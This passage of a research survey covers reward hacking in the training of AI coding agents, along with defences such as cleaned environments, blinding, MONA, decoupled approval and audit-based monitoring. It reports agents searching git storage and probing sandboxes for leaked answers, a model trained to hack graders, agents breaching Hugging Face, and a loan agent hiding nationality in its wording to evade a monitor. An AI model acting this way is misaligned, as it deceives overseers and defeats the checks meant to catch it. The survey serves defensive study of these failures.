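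### Xiaomi's measures for MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi combined these masks with other measures when it trained MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The company had seen a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments, so its first measure was to make training examples from the hacks it had observed. In these examples, the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues from the written task. Xiaomi added them to a training stage before reinforcement learning and reports that they improved the model's alignment, but it gives no figure for the effect.

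Xiaomi then prepared the coding environments by removing later history and build leftovers, cleaning the caches and isolating the containers from the network. It also told the agents not to retrieve existing solutions. For every task, a coding agent made four attempts, and an auditing agent examined the patches, test results and full records of the work to find tests that accepted wrong solutions or rejected right ones. Xiaomi also used the attempts to look for hacks.

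Next, Xiaomi had a hack agent attack the prepared environments. It gave the agent examples of known exploits, such as recovering the solution from a cache or from a preinstalled copy of the project, and asked it to look for new ones. The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that the cleanup had missed. Xiaomi improved the cleanup and the access restrictions and ran the agent again, which exposed further weaknesses. Xiaomi repeated this process until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

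During training, Xiaomi regularly audited the rollouts for exploits that the hack agent had missed and used the findings to improve the environments further. A grader also set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both models.

A rate just under 2% would still mean about 500 hacks per training step, since each step used 25,088 rollouts (1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each). The figure also covers only hacks that Xiaomi detected. The online grader counts a rollout as a confirmed hack if there is evidence that it depended on an external or leaked answer, so an agent that exploited a weak test in some other way might not be counted.

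The figure also does not show how well masking works by itself, because the grader was withholding reward from hacks at the same time and the model had already seen the corrective examples. Xiaomi does not compare the run with one that used uncleaned environments, so it is unknown how much each measure contributed or whether honest performance suffered. The masks did not prevent learning, however. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the Pro model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during training and the Flash model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

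The environments may also have been less clean than Xiaomi's last search suggested. Gui cites a 2026 blog post by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, titled *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer...*. The title doesn't make clear whether these are the tasks Xiaomi trained on or the roughly 3,000 software tasks Xiaomi released. If they are the training tasks, the title conflicts with the result of Xiaomi's search, perhaps because Vals AI looked in places that the hack agent had missed.

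### Whether agents still search for an answer

A hack is confirmed only if the agent finds an answer and uses it. An agent that searches and finds nothing is not counted, so agents could be searching often even when the rate of confirmed hacks is low.

Gui tested for this habit by giving agents difficult tasks in an environment that he had tried to clear of all answers. He blocked the network, removed future commits and deleted leftover objects from Git's storage. The agents could read the code and propose a repair but not edit anything. Ten of the 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, five from the video software FFmpeg and five from the compiler project LLVM. He chose tasks that models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and ran nine models three times on each.

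Eight of the models searched for the answer on at least some tasks. Typically they tried to solve the problem honestly and began to search when they got stuck. Gui sorts the searches into three levels of severity:

- looking for later commits through the project's version history
- reading Git's internal storage to recover commits that no branch points to
- searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox

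On a Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the repair might still be somewhere in the copied project. It searched the history, tried the network and searched the file system before making its own plan. GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that FFmpeg had published a fix for its task and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out a repair from the code.

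The models varied widely. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Gui recorded searches by each of the two MiniMax models on nine, but Kimi K2.7 had only one entry, for looking up installed packages. Claude Opus 4.8, the ninth model and Gui's baseline, also had one entry of that kind across all 20 tasks. Gui considers it ordinary engineering because the task was to repair a build system. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the behavior users reported earlier. Cursor's audit suggests more caution, since its auditor found retrieved answers in Claude Opus 4.8's rollouts. The two studies used different tasks and different access to answers, and a model may well behave differently when an answer is available.

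MiMo-V2.6-Flash is among the models that searched. Gui recorded its attempts on four of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, including the build task, where some of this behavior was probably legitimate. Xiaomi had trained the model in cleaned environments, with corrective examples and zero reward for confirmed hacks, so the habit persisted to some extent despite these measures.

These results show that searching is common but give only a rough estimate of its frequency. Gui used only 20 tasks, which he selected to be hard enough to provoke the behavior. His tables combine the three runs for each model and task, so a model that searched once looks the same as one that searched every time. He could not test the GPT models because their API was incompatible with his setup, and he left out the Qwen models.

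The count also depends on the definition of cheating. Gui accepts routine browsing of the project history as honest, but he counts some searches of installed libraries and packages as the most severe form of cheating. He makes an exception for the build task, but a different task concerned the dependencies of a Linux package, where a programmer might have equally good reasons to look at what is installed. The prompts he describes gave the agents a role, a set of tools and a read-only mode. He mentions no rule against looking up the published fix, which many programmers would consider a sensible first step. The searches are therefore better evidence of what agents will try than of their willingness to break rules.

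MIRI reports that when the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried to get around the block. Gui cites audits that found attempted shortcuts in most rollouts of several open models. Cutting off network access did not end the attempts, but prompts that named the forbidden sources reduced them.

### Why the habit can survive in a clean environment

How GRPO assigns advantages suggests why masking may leave the habit of searching in place. If an agent searches without success and then solves the task honestly, the rollout earns the full reward, and training reinforces the search along with the solution. But if searching makes no difference to whether a rollout passes, the updates that encourage it and those that discourage it will roughly cancel out, since the advantages within a group average zero.

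Training may still discourage useless searches somewhat. Agents that search because they are stuck probably fail more often than others in their group, and their negative advantages would make searching less likely. Xiaomi also lowers the reward of successful rollouts that are much longer than others in the same group, which should reduce wasted effort.

Both pressures are weakest on the hardest tasks, where the searches are most common. If every rollout in a group fails, none has an advantage, and Xiaomi drops the group from training. Its length penalty applies only to groups whose pass rate exceeds a threshold. Nobody has measured how much these gaps contribute to the searches, but they show that an environment can make an exploit useless without teaching the policy to stop trying it.

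Instructions can change how often an agent hacks even when its opportunity to do so stays the same. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tried four prompts on short programming problems with contradictory tests. All four told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to pass them all, and GPT-5 hacked 92% of the problems. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and the rate fell to 1%. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. The wording mattered less on the longer SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

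Letting agents report a faulty task and end the attempt had a larger effect on those tasks. GPT-5's hack rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The researchers describe the loss in ordinary performance as relatively small. This option may also be useful in training, because some tasks will have faulty tests, and an agent that can only pass or fail earns no reward for reporting them. However, the experiment did not involve training, and if the designer rewarded stopping, agents could learn to stop as a way to avoid hard tasks.

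### Where the habit comes from

Gui believes that models learned to search for answers through reinforcement learning in environments that leaked them. This is plausible, since such training would have rewarded successful searches, but he inferred it from the finished models, without access to earlier versions or the training environments. Models could also have learned to look for existing fixes from their other training data, which contains many examples of programmers doing so.

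*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a more direct test of the effect of flawed environments, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, hacked and cheated in dozens of documented cases. On tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it in a prompt that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible in its environment.

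The experiment makes Gui's explanation more credible because it shows that training in flawed environments can produce a general habit of hacking graded tasks. It does not establish that other models acquired their habits this way. It also suggests that signs of grading can trigger hacking. If so, hiding the grader might reduce both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

### When agents leave the environment

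Isolating an agent masks an exploit only as long as the agent cannot get through the barrier, and an agent that does get through can harm outsiders. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* refers to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's researchers later put Hacker Opus in a simulation of the conditions behind that incident, and the essay cites its decision there as an example of how readily it hacks.

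A failed barrier also makes searching more dangerous. In Gui's sandbox, a search of the whole machine found only the contents of a disposable container. He points out that the same search on a programmer's own computer could reach private files, other projects and login credentials.

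## Blinding the agent to information about its reward

Some cues have to stay in the environment, such as a task description that makes it obvious someone will grade the answer. Blinding leaves such a cue in place and trains or builds the agent so that its decisions cannot depend on it. Amodei and colleagues proposed blinding in 2016 without testing it, and a small maze example published the following year shows what it could achieve.

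### The absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a set of simple environments in which an agent moves one square at a time. In the "absent supervisor" task, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct route crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The designer wants the agent to avoid the tile in every episode, so the measure of true performance subtracts 30 points for crossing it even when the supervisor is absent.

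According to the tests in DeepMind's published code for these environments, *ai safety gridworlds*, the shortcut takes 3 steps and the detour takes 9. The shortcut therefore gives a reward of 47 without the supervisor and 17 with it, while the detour always gives 41. An agent that can see the supervisor does best by taking the shortcut only when it is unsupervised. If the agent cannot tell whether the supervisor is present, the shortcut's average reward is (47 + 17) / 2 = 32, so the agent does best by always taking the detour.

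| Supervisor's presence | Best policy | Average reward | Average true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Shortcut when unsupervised, otherwise detour | 44 | 29 |
| Hidden | Always the detour | 41 | 41 |

Blinding lowers the agent's reward by 3 points and raises its true performance by 12. But this works only because the supervisor is present often enough. If the supervisor is present with probability q, the shortcut gives a blind agent an average reward of 47 − 30q, which is more than the detour's 41 whenever q is below 20%. At 10%, a blind agent would always take the shortcut, and its true performance would be 17. An agent that could see the supervisor would take the detour when supervised, which would raise its average true performance to 19.4. A designer who can check only one rollout in ten would need a punishment of more than 60 points to make blinding work here.

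Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, and both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. They suggested either inspecting the agent at random, so that it always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching, or penalizing it in proportion to the mutual information between its actions and the supervisor's presence. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In this maze, if an agent follows the cue, its route shows whether the supervisor is present, which is one bit of information. A penalty of more than 3 points per bit would therefore make following the cue worse than always taking the detour. Ruling out policies that take the shortcut only occasionally would require a little over 6 points per bit.

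### Training an encoder against an adversary

Deleting the forbidden variable from the agent's input may not be enough. In the maze, the supervisor's presence appears both as a separate signal and as extra tiles beside the board, so an agent without the signal could still detect the supervisor from the tiles. A realistic environment may contain many such traces, and the designer is unlikely to know them all. Adversarial representation learning uses a second network to find them.

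Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to classifiers that should not take account of a person's gender or race. They trace it back to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. An encoder turns the input X into an internal representation R, and a predictor uses R to do the task. An adversary tries to recover the forbidden variable S, which is 0 or 1, from the same R. If the designer has no need to reconstruct the input from R, the objective is

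min over encoder and predictor, max over adversary, of γE + βD,

where E is the predictor's error and

D = average of [S log Adv(R) + (1 − S) log(1 − Adv(R))].

Here Adv(R) is the probability that the adversary assigns to S = 1. D is at most zero, and it approaches zero as the adversary's guesses become confident and correct. The weights γ and β determine how much accuracy the designer will trade for concealment. Without the task term, the encoder could succeed by giving every input the same representation.

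Training alternates between the two sides:

1. The encoder processes a batch of examples, and the adversary guesses S for each one.
2. The algorithm adjusts the adversary to raise D.
3. On the next batch, it adjusts the encoder and predictor to lower γE + βD, which pushes the encoder to remove whatever the adversary was using.
4. It repeats these steps until training ends.

The link to mutual information comes from considering the best possible adversary, which always outputs the true probability of S given R. Its D equals −H(S|R), where H(S|R) is the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing R. If H(S) is the uncertainty beforehand, then

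I(R;S) = H(S) − H(S|R) = H(S) + max D.

H(S) is fixed, so lowering the best adversary's score lowers the mutual information between R and S by the same amount. If the mutual information reaches zero, nothing the agent computes from R alone can depend on S.

An adversary may be weaker than the best possible one, so its loss gives only a lower bound on the leak. Suppose S is a coin flip, which carries one bit. An adversary with an average loss of 0.4 bits proves that at least 0.6 bits remain in R. If the loss is 1 bit, the adversary has found nothing, but a better one might still find some information about S. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) therefore evaluates an encoder by freezing it and training a new adversary on its output. It treats the adversary used in training as only a proxy for this unknown one. In an agent, the rest of the policy is such an adversary,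 because training will teach it to use any remaining trace of S that raises reward.

The encoder and adversary also have to stay balanced. Edwards and Storkey explain that the encoder gets only weak gradients if the adversary is too good, and uninformative ones if it is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary's updates when the adversary's accuracy rose above about 90%, and the encoder's updates when that accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped. They offer no guarantee that training converges. On census and hospital records, they report significant improvements over an earlier method in most comparisons. A more recent variant, *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025), splits the representation into a part for the task and a residual part, but it is also about classification.

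A designer could blind a reinforcement learning agent by replacing the predictor's error with the training algorithm's usual loss. This raises problems that don't arise with a classifier. An agent collects observations over many steps, so the adversary must examine everything the policy remembers. The agent can also look for the cue, for example by opening another file. The designer also needs to know the value of S for each training example, so the method is limited to cues the designer can name and label.

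### What blinding costs

A forbidden variable often helps with the task too, as visible tests help a coding agent, so hiding it can hurt performance. For fair classifiers, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound on the combined error for two groups when a representation hides which group a case belongs to. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates the bound for single groups, showing that at least one must have an error rate of at least half the difference between the groups' base rates.

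Suppose an agent has to decide whether a task is faulty. Of the tasks with a certain cue, 70% are faulty, compared with 30% of those without it. If the agent's decisions are independent of the cue, it must call the same share p of both groups faulty. Its error rate is at least |0.7 − p| for tasks with the cue and |0.3 − p| for tasks without it. These add up to at least 0.4 for any p, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. This holds even if an agent that didn't have to ignore the cue could have decided every case correctly.

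In the absent supervisor task, the right route is the same whether or not the supervisor is there, so hiding the supervisor's presence from the agent does not reduce its true performance. Blinding is therefore best suited to variables that carry information about the grading but not about the task.

A less strict rule, *equalized odds*, requires independence only among cases with the same right answer. A perfect agent would satisfy it even when the base rates differ. But a designer needs the right answers to enforce it in training, and one who had them for every case would have less need to blind the agent.

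Strict blinding can also remove more than the designer intends. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) constructed a set of loan applications in which the correct decision always matches the applicant's nationality and matches the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. The agent is supposed to ignore nationality. If it decides by cash flow alone, it is right in 70% of cases, which lowers its measured accuracy by 30 percentage points. But cash flow also predicts nationality 70% of the time, so an encoder that removed all mutual information with nationality would have to discard the sign of the cash flow too. With equally large nationality groups, the agent could then do no better than guessing.

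### A language model that hid a variable and still used it

The loan task also comes close to testing blinding on a language model. The agent, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrites the application without the applicant's nationality, then uses only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. A second copy of the model monitors the rewriting and penalizes any mention of nationality, even an implicit one. The rewriting step acts as an encoder and the monitor as its adversary, although the monitor stayed fixed during training.

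With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than is possible without using nationality. To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, keeping the same answers as correct. The agent's performance dropped sharply. It had learned to convey the nationality through the wording of its summaries. The result was similar across five random seeds.

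The monitor had little influence on this outcome. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the agent still conveyed it indirectly. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with an adversary that kept learning. Still, it shows that a low detection rate is poor evidence of blindness, and that a better test is to change the hidden variable and see whether the decisions change.

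The agent learned this code because its reward for rewriting in the first step also rose when the loan decision in the second step improved. An adversarial encoder has the same incentive, since the task loss rewards it for passing on any useful information that the adversary misses. Other designs let the agent keep the information but remove the incentive to exploit it.

### Scoring an action the agent did not take

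*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes a training method for agents that can interfere with their own feedback. In ordinary training, an action that inflates the score also receives the inflated score, so training reinforces it. Decoupled approval breaks this link by drawing two actions independently from the policy at each step. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less probable according to its score.

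Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores at 0 but which adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering. With decoupling and a policy that chooses each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the score for either queried action. Working then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

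In general, if k is the query and tampering adds an amount c to the true approval δ(s,k) in state s, the average update is

E[(δ(s,k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k) ∇log π(k|s)].

The term with c vanishes because the query is independent of the action taken and the average of ∇log π(k|s) is zero. The proof assumes that tampering changes the score of every possible query by the same amount. Many real exploits would violate this assumption. For example, an agent that edited a test to accept one particular wrong program would raise only that program's score.

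The researchers tested the method in a 3D environment where the agent collects apples. Movable blocks store the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its score by moving them. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
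| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Reference agent with secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval and optimizing one step at a time. Agents trained this way still tampered when they came across the blocks, but they did not seek them out. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering. The decoupled agents earned about 7% less return than the reference agent with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and 20% less with Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is.

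These figures are probably optimistic. The approval came from a network that the researchers had trained with the true rewards, so the agent's supervisor was already good at the task. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term consequences of each action without that training. The results are also averages over only two seeds.

Tom Everitt's *current reward function optimization* separates the agent from its feedback in another way. As Uesato and colleagues describe it, the system uses recorded data to learn separate models of the environment and the reward. It then trains the policy entirely inside these models, where its actions cannot affect the real reward mechanism. However, the policy can only be as good as the models, and it may learn to exploit their errors. Uesato and colleagues believed they had run the first experimental study of tampering incentives with neural network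 policies, so Everitt's design had probably not been tested in a comparable way by 2020.

Everitt and colleagues also proved in 2017 that no agent can learn the task if tampering can distort feedback in arbitrary ways. They proposed letting agents learn about a state's reward from other states as well. According to Leike and colleagues, several sources make it easier for an agent to detect and discard corrupted feedback.

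### Rewarding each step without its later results

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, extends the one-step approach to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer considers promising. It gains nothing from an early step that secretly prepares a later hack.

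In the loan task, the quality of the final decision therefore no longer affects the reward for the rewriting. With otherwise identical feedback, the MONA agent achieved about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance. Its decisions thus did not depend on the forbidden variable, and this required neither training an adversary nor discarding cash flow.

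Farquhar and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA received less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests, across ten seeds. The researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so it is hard to say how large the benefit would be for a normal model.

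A simpler experiment varied how far ahead the agent optimized. An agent in a small grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole, after which a camera was supposed to end the episode. When the agent optimized far enough ahead, it learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice, but the fully myopic agent did not. As the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

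The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. The researchers tried computing it by having a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and scoring the result. The agent learned to influence the frozen model's decision through its summaries, and nationality affected the outcome again. This rule is a serious restriction for coding environments, where the reward usually comes from running the finished program. A designer could still use that reward for the final step, but would need another way to judge the earlier steps.

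MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that hard-codes the expected outputs. If the designer treats a whole rollout as one step, editing the tests and submitting the result is also a single-step hack. The designer therefore has to divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

How much performance the agent loses depends on how good the overseer is. An agent trained this way will not learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's 37th move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. In January 2025 they thought the method was probably unnecessary for systems at the time and advised developers to try more monitoring and detection first. They also warned that more capable agents may learn to misbehave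 undetected, as their own loan agent had done.

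## Detecting exploits while training runs

A monitor cannot tell a hack from a real solution using only the tasks, rollouts and rewards that training already records, because the verifier gives both the same reward. Two theoretical results make this limit precise and show what else a monitor needs.

### What the reward record cannot show

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study an agent whose observed reward may differ from its true reward. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which an unknown corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, then every world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds,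 and behavior that earns high true reward in one earns low true reward in the other.

Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in one world earns a true reward of 90 and the worst earns 10. A policy that earns x in this world earns 100 − x in the mirror world, so the best and worst rewards there are also 90 and 10. The policy falls short of the best by 90 − x in the first world and by x − 10 in the mirror world. These shortfalls add up to 80, so at least one is 40 or more, which is half of what the worst policy loses. More generally, the theorem shows that in the worst case every agent loses at least half as much as the worst possible agent.

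Progress therefore requires an assumption about where corruption can occur. Everitt and colleagues assume that designers have secured some states, where the observed reward is always true, and that only a limited number of other states are corrupt. Even then, agents that tried to infer the true reward from the observed one could do almost as badly as possible. The researchers got better results by giving agents richer feedback or by limiting how hard they optimized.

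Moya, Thornley and Lin reached a similar conclusion about verifiers in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026). They give the monitor a record of every task, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters and gradients, but no other evidence of correctness. They assume that the verifier never changes, gives a reward of 1 or 0, and accepts every correct answer.

Now compare two cases, one in which every accepted answer is correct and another in which some are wrong. Training starts from the same policy in both cases, and with the same random choices it samples the same answers, receives the same verdicts and makes the same updates. The records are therefore identical at every step, which has three consequences:

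- No monitor can tell whether there are any hacks. Its detection rate in the second case equals its false alarm rate in the first.
- Even a designer who knows that hacks exist cannot build a monitor that is guaranteed to label an accepted answer correctly. For every such answer, there is a possible truth under which the monitor is wrong at least half the time.
- No correction based on this record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers, because an answer that is a hack in one possible case is correct in another.

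Allowing for a verifier that rejects some correct answers does not help, since it only adds possibilities. But these limits apply to guarantees that must hold in every possible case. Moya and colleagues point out that knowledge of the task can rule out some possibilities, and their argument may then no longer apply. A judge model uses such knowledge when it recognizes a rewritten test.

The results also explain why rising reward is poor evidence of progress. Under the same assumptions, the share of correct answers equals the acceptance rate times one minus the hacked share of accepted answers. The reward can therefore improve while the policy gets worse:

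| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the verifier accepts | 50% | 60% |
| Hacked share of accepted answers | 10% | 30% |
| Hacks among all answers | 5% | 18% |
| Correct answers | 45% | 42% |

If the hacked share had stayed constant, the extra acceptance would have raised correctness by 9 points. But the shift toward hacks lowered it by 12 points, so correctness fell by 3 overall while the reward rose by 10.

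An early check can also mislead. In simple simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness and reward both improved when hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, but correctness fell throughout when they made up 50%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so an early audit would have found real improvement. One reason is that hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the share can grow faster as it gets larger.

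### Where the missing information can come from

A designer can get evidence about correctness, or about how a rollout earned its reward, from several sources. Each has different blind spots.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, hidden verifier | Accepted answers that fail stricter tests | Errors both verifiers accept, and cheating by rollouts that also solve the task | Writing and running more tests |
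| Checks on protected files | Changes to tests, grading code or stored rewards | Copied answers and code that exploits weak tests | Little computation, but someone must list what to protect |
| Replay in a clean environment | Passes that depended on changes to the agent's workspace | Copied answers and code that exploits weak tests | A second run, and false alarms if honest work needs a missing file |
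| Comparison on new inputs | Code that behaves differently from a reference solution | Errors on inputs nobody tried | A reference solution, suitable inputs and a review of the differences |
| Judge model | Suspicious steps, including kinds nobody listed in advance | Subtle errors and hacks that look legitimate | A model call for each rollout |
| Activation probe | Internal patterns that accompany known hacks | Hacks unlike its training examples | Labeled examples and access to the policy's internals |
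| Human audit | Whether an unusual solution is legitimate | Hacks outside the sample, and some that reviewers overlook | Expert time |

A hidden verifier seems the most direct way to detect exploits, though it can also count honest mistakes as hacks. The research group EleutherAI gave coding tasks both an exploitable and a secure verifier and used the difference between their rewards to measure hacking. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that many of the "hacks" in one run were honest but faulty programs that had passed weak tests. The distinction doesn't affect the true pass rate, since the programs are wrong either way, but it matters if the designer wants to know whether the policy is learning to cheat.

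Measured hack rates can also understate how often a policy uses an exploit, and this error can be larger. In a LeetCode programming environment, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted a rollout as a hack if it passed the exploitable check but failed the real tests run by a hidden verifier. Late in three of the paper's training runs, 36% to 52% of rollouts counted as hacks. But 84% to 95% of the programs defined their own tests. Many of these also solved the problem, so they passed the hidden verifier and were not counted, although the policy had clearly learned the exploit. A simple check for redefined tests would have flagged them.

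Comparing solutions on new inputs produces many differences that someone has to interpret. In Rajan's audit of accepted patches, most of the differences were not clear errors.

### Setting the threshold for a judge or a probe

Judge models and probes can flag hacks that nobody has written a specific check for. But they return a score, so the designer must decide how high a score must be to count as a hack. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built both kinds of monitor for a 4-billion-parameter policy. In their three environments, the policy could earn reward by overwriting tests, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or adding invented facts to a biography.

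Their judge, a much larger model with 235 billion parameters, scored each response from 0 to 10. Its prompt described the environment and reward hacking in general but did not mention the loophole. The probe was a small network that scored the policy's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, from 0 to 1. The researchers trained it on related datasets from outside the environment.

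The researchers set both thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on validation data. Each training step used 256 rollouts, so a step with no hacks would still produce about 13 flags. They also needed labeled examples from the environment to set the judge's threshold, which they found difficult to calibrate otherwise. A designer facing an unknown loophole would not have such examples.

Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy on a validation set before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training, because policies penalized by the monitor learned to evade it.

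A probe's labels also determine what it learns to detect. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a code-generation monitor trained on labels of what each rollout did. The labels come from hidden tests and a judge, but the monitor does not receive their results as input. An earlier monitor learned from labels of whether a hacking model or a control model wrote the rollout, so it might have learned to recognize the model instead of the hack. Labeling each rollout also makes it possible to compare training the monitor on attempted shortcuts with training it on successful exploits. The distinction matters in an environment like LeetCode, where many rollouts that attempt a shortcut also contain a correct solution.

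### Using audits to correct training

Audits can also change what the policy learns. Moya and colleagues define an audit as a check that reveals whether an accepted answer is correct. Training the policy away from the hacks that audits find can make correct answers less likely along with the hacks, because the same parameters produce both. This happened at first in one of their simulations.

Their *projected audit correction* avoids this by removing any part of the push that would change the acceptance rate. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance probability, which is the direction ordinary training follows, and let h be the gradient of the probability of a hack. The corrected update is

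g − λ [h − (h·g / g·g) g],

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The expression in square brackets is the part of h at right angles to g, so subtracting it leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged for a very small step. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so the correction adds to correct answers whatever probability it takes from hacks. For hacks to become rarer overall, the correction must be stronger than the pressure toward hacks from the verifier's reward.

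The researchers proved this for exact gradients and audits that cover every hack the policy produces. They also tested the correction under less ideal conditions. A language model with half a billion parameters had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each task included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest, so copying it was a hack. Ordinary GRPO produced the collapse to 2.2% correct answers described earlier. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

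This is an easy case, with one known exploit and audits that are always right. Sparse audits also make the estimated correction noisy, because each audited hack represents many unaudited ones. A single update may then go in the wrong direction even if the correction is right on average.

### Choosing which rollouts to audit

Li and colleagues asked how to best use a limited number of audits. In their setup, a cheap verifier scores every rollout and a stronger one checks only some of those that passed. GRPO reinforces a passing rollout, including an undetected hack, more strongly when fewer others in its group pass. In the groups of 16 used on LeetCode, a lone pass has an advantage of 3.75, but if 15 pass, each has an advantage of only 0.25.

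The method sorts the groups by their number of passes and audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest, until it has checked a fixed share of all passes. This order prioritizes the groups where hacks gain the most, which aren't necessarily those where hacks are most common. In the first five steps on LeetCode, however, 55% to 63% of its audits found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% when the groups were audited in random order.

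A caught hack receives 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b the reward for an ordinary failure. On LeetCode, a was 3.5 and b was 0.5, so the hack received −2.5. In a group where every pass is a hack and every other rollout receives b, this penalty exactly reverses the advantages. Giving the hacks only the failure reward would make every advantage zero, so training would neither reinforce nor discourage them.

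The researchers started from a policy that hacked in 24% of rollouts and trained it for 40 more steps. With the same penalty, and audits of a third of the passes, the order of the audits decided the outcome:

| Passes audited | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passes at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Near zero |

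The ranges cover three seeds. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many audits as either random method, because the audit budget shrank with the number of passes, which fell as hacks disappeared. On held-out problems, hacks made up at most 0.3% of responses after this method, compared with 49% to 62% after audits in random order, but accuracy was not detectably different.

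The audit budget still has to be large enough. Auditing 10% of passes left late hacking at 40% and 45% in two seeds, while auditing 20% reduced it to below 0.3% in both. The penalty also mattered. When the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step but gave caught hacks only the failure reward, 46% of late rollouts were still hacks.

Random auditing failed in these cases but worked for Moya and colleagues, who audited a random quarter of accepted answers. The difference is probably in how much each caught hack counts. Moya and colleagues recommend dividing an audited hack's contribution by its chance of selection, so that on average the correction equals that of a full audit. When Li and colleagues scaled random audits similarly in Countdown-Code, an arithmetic environment, late hacking fell below 1% in every run.

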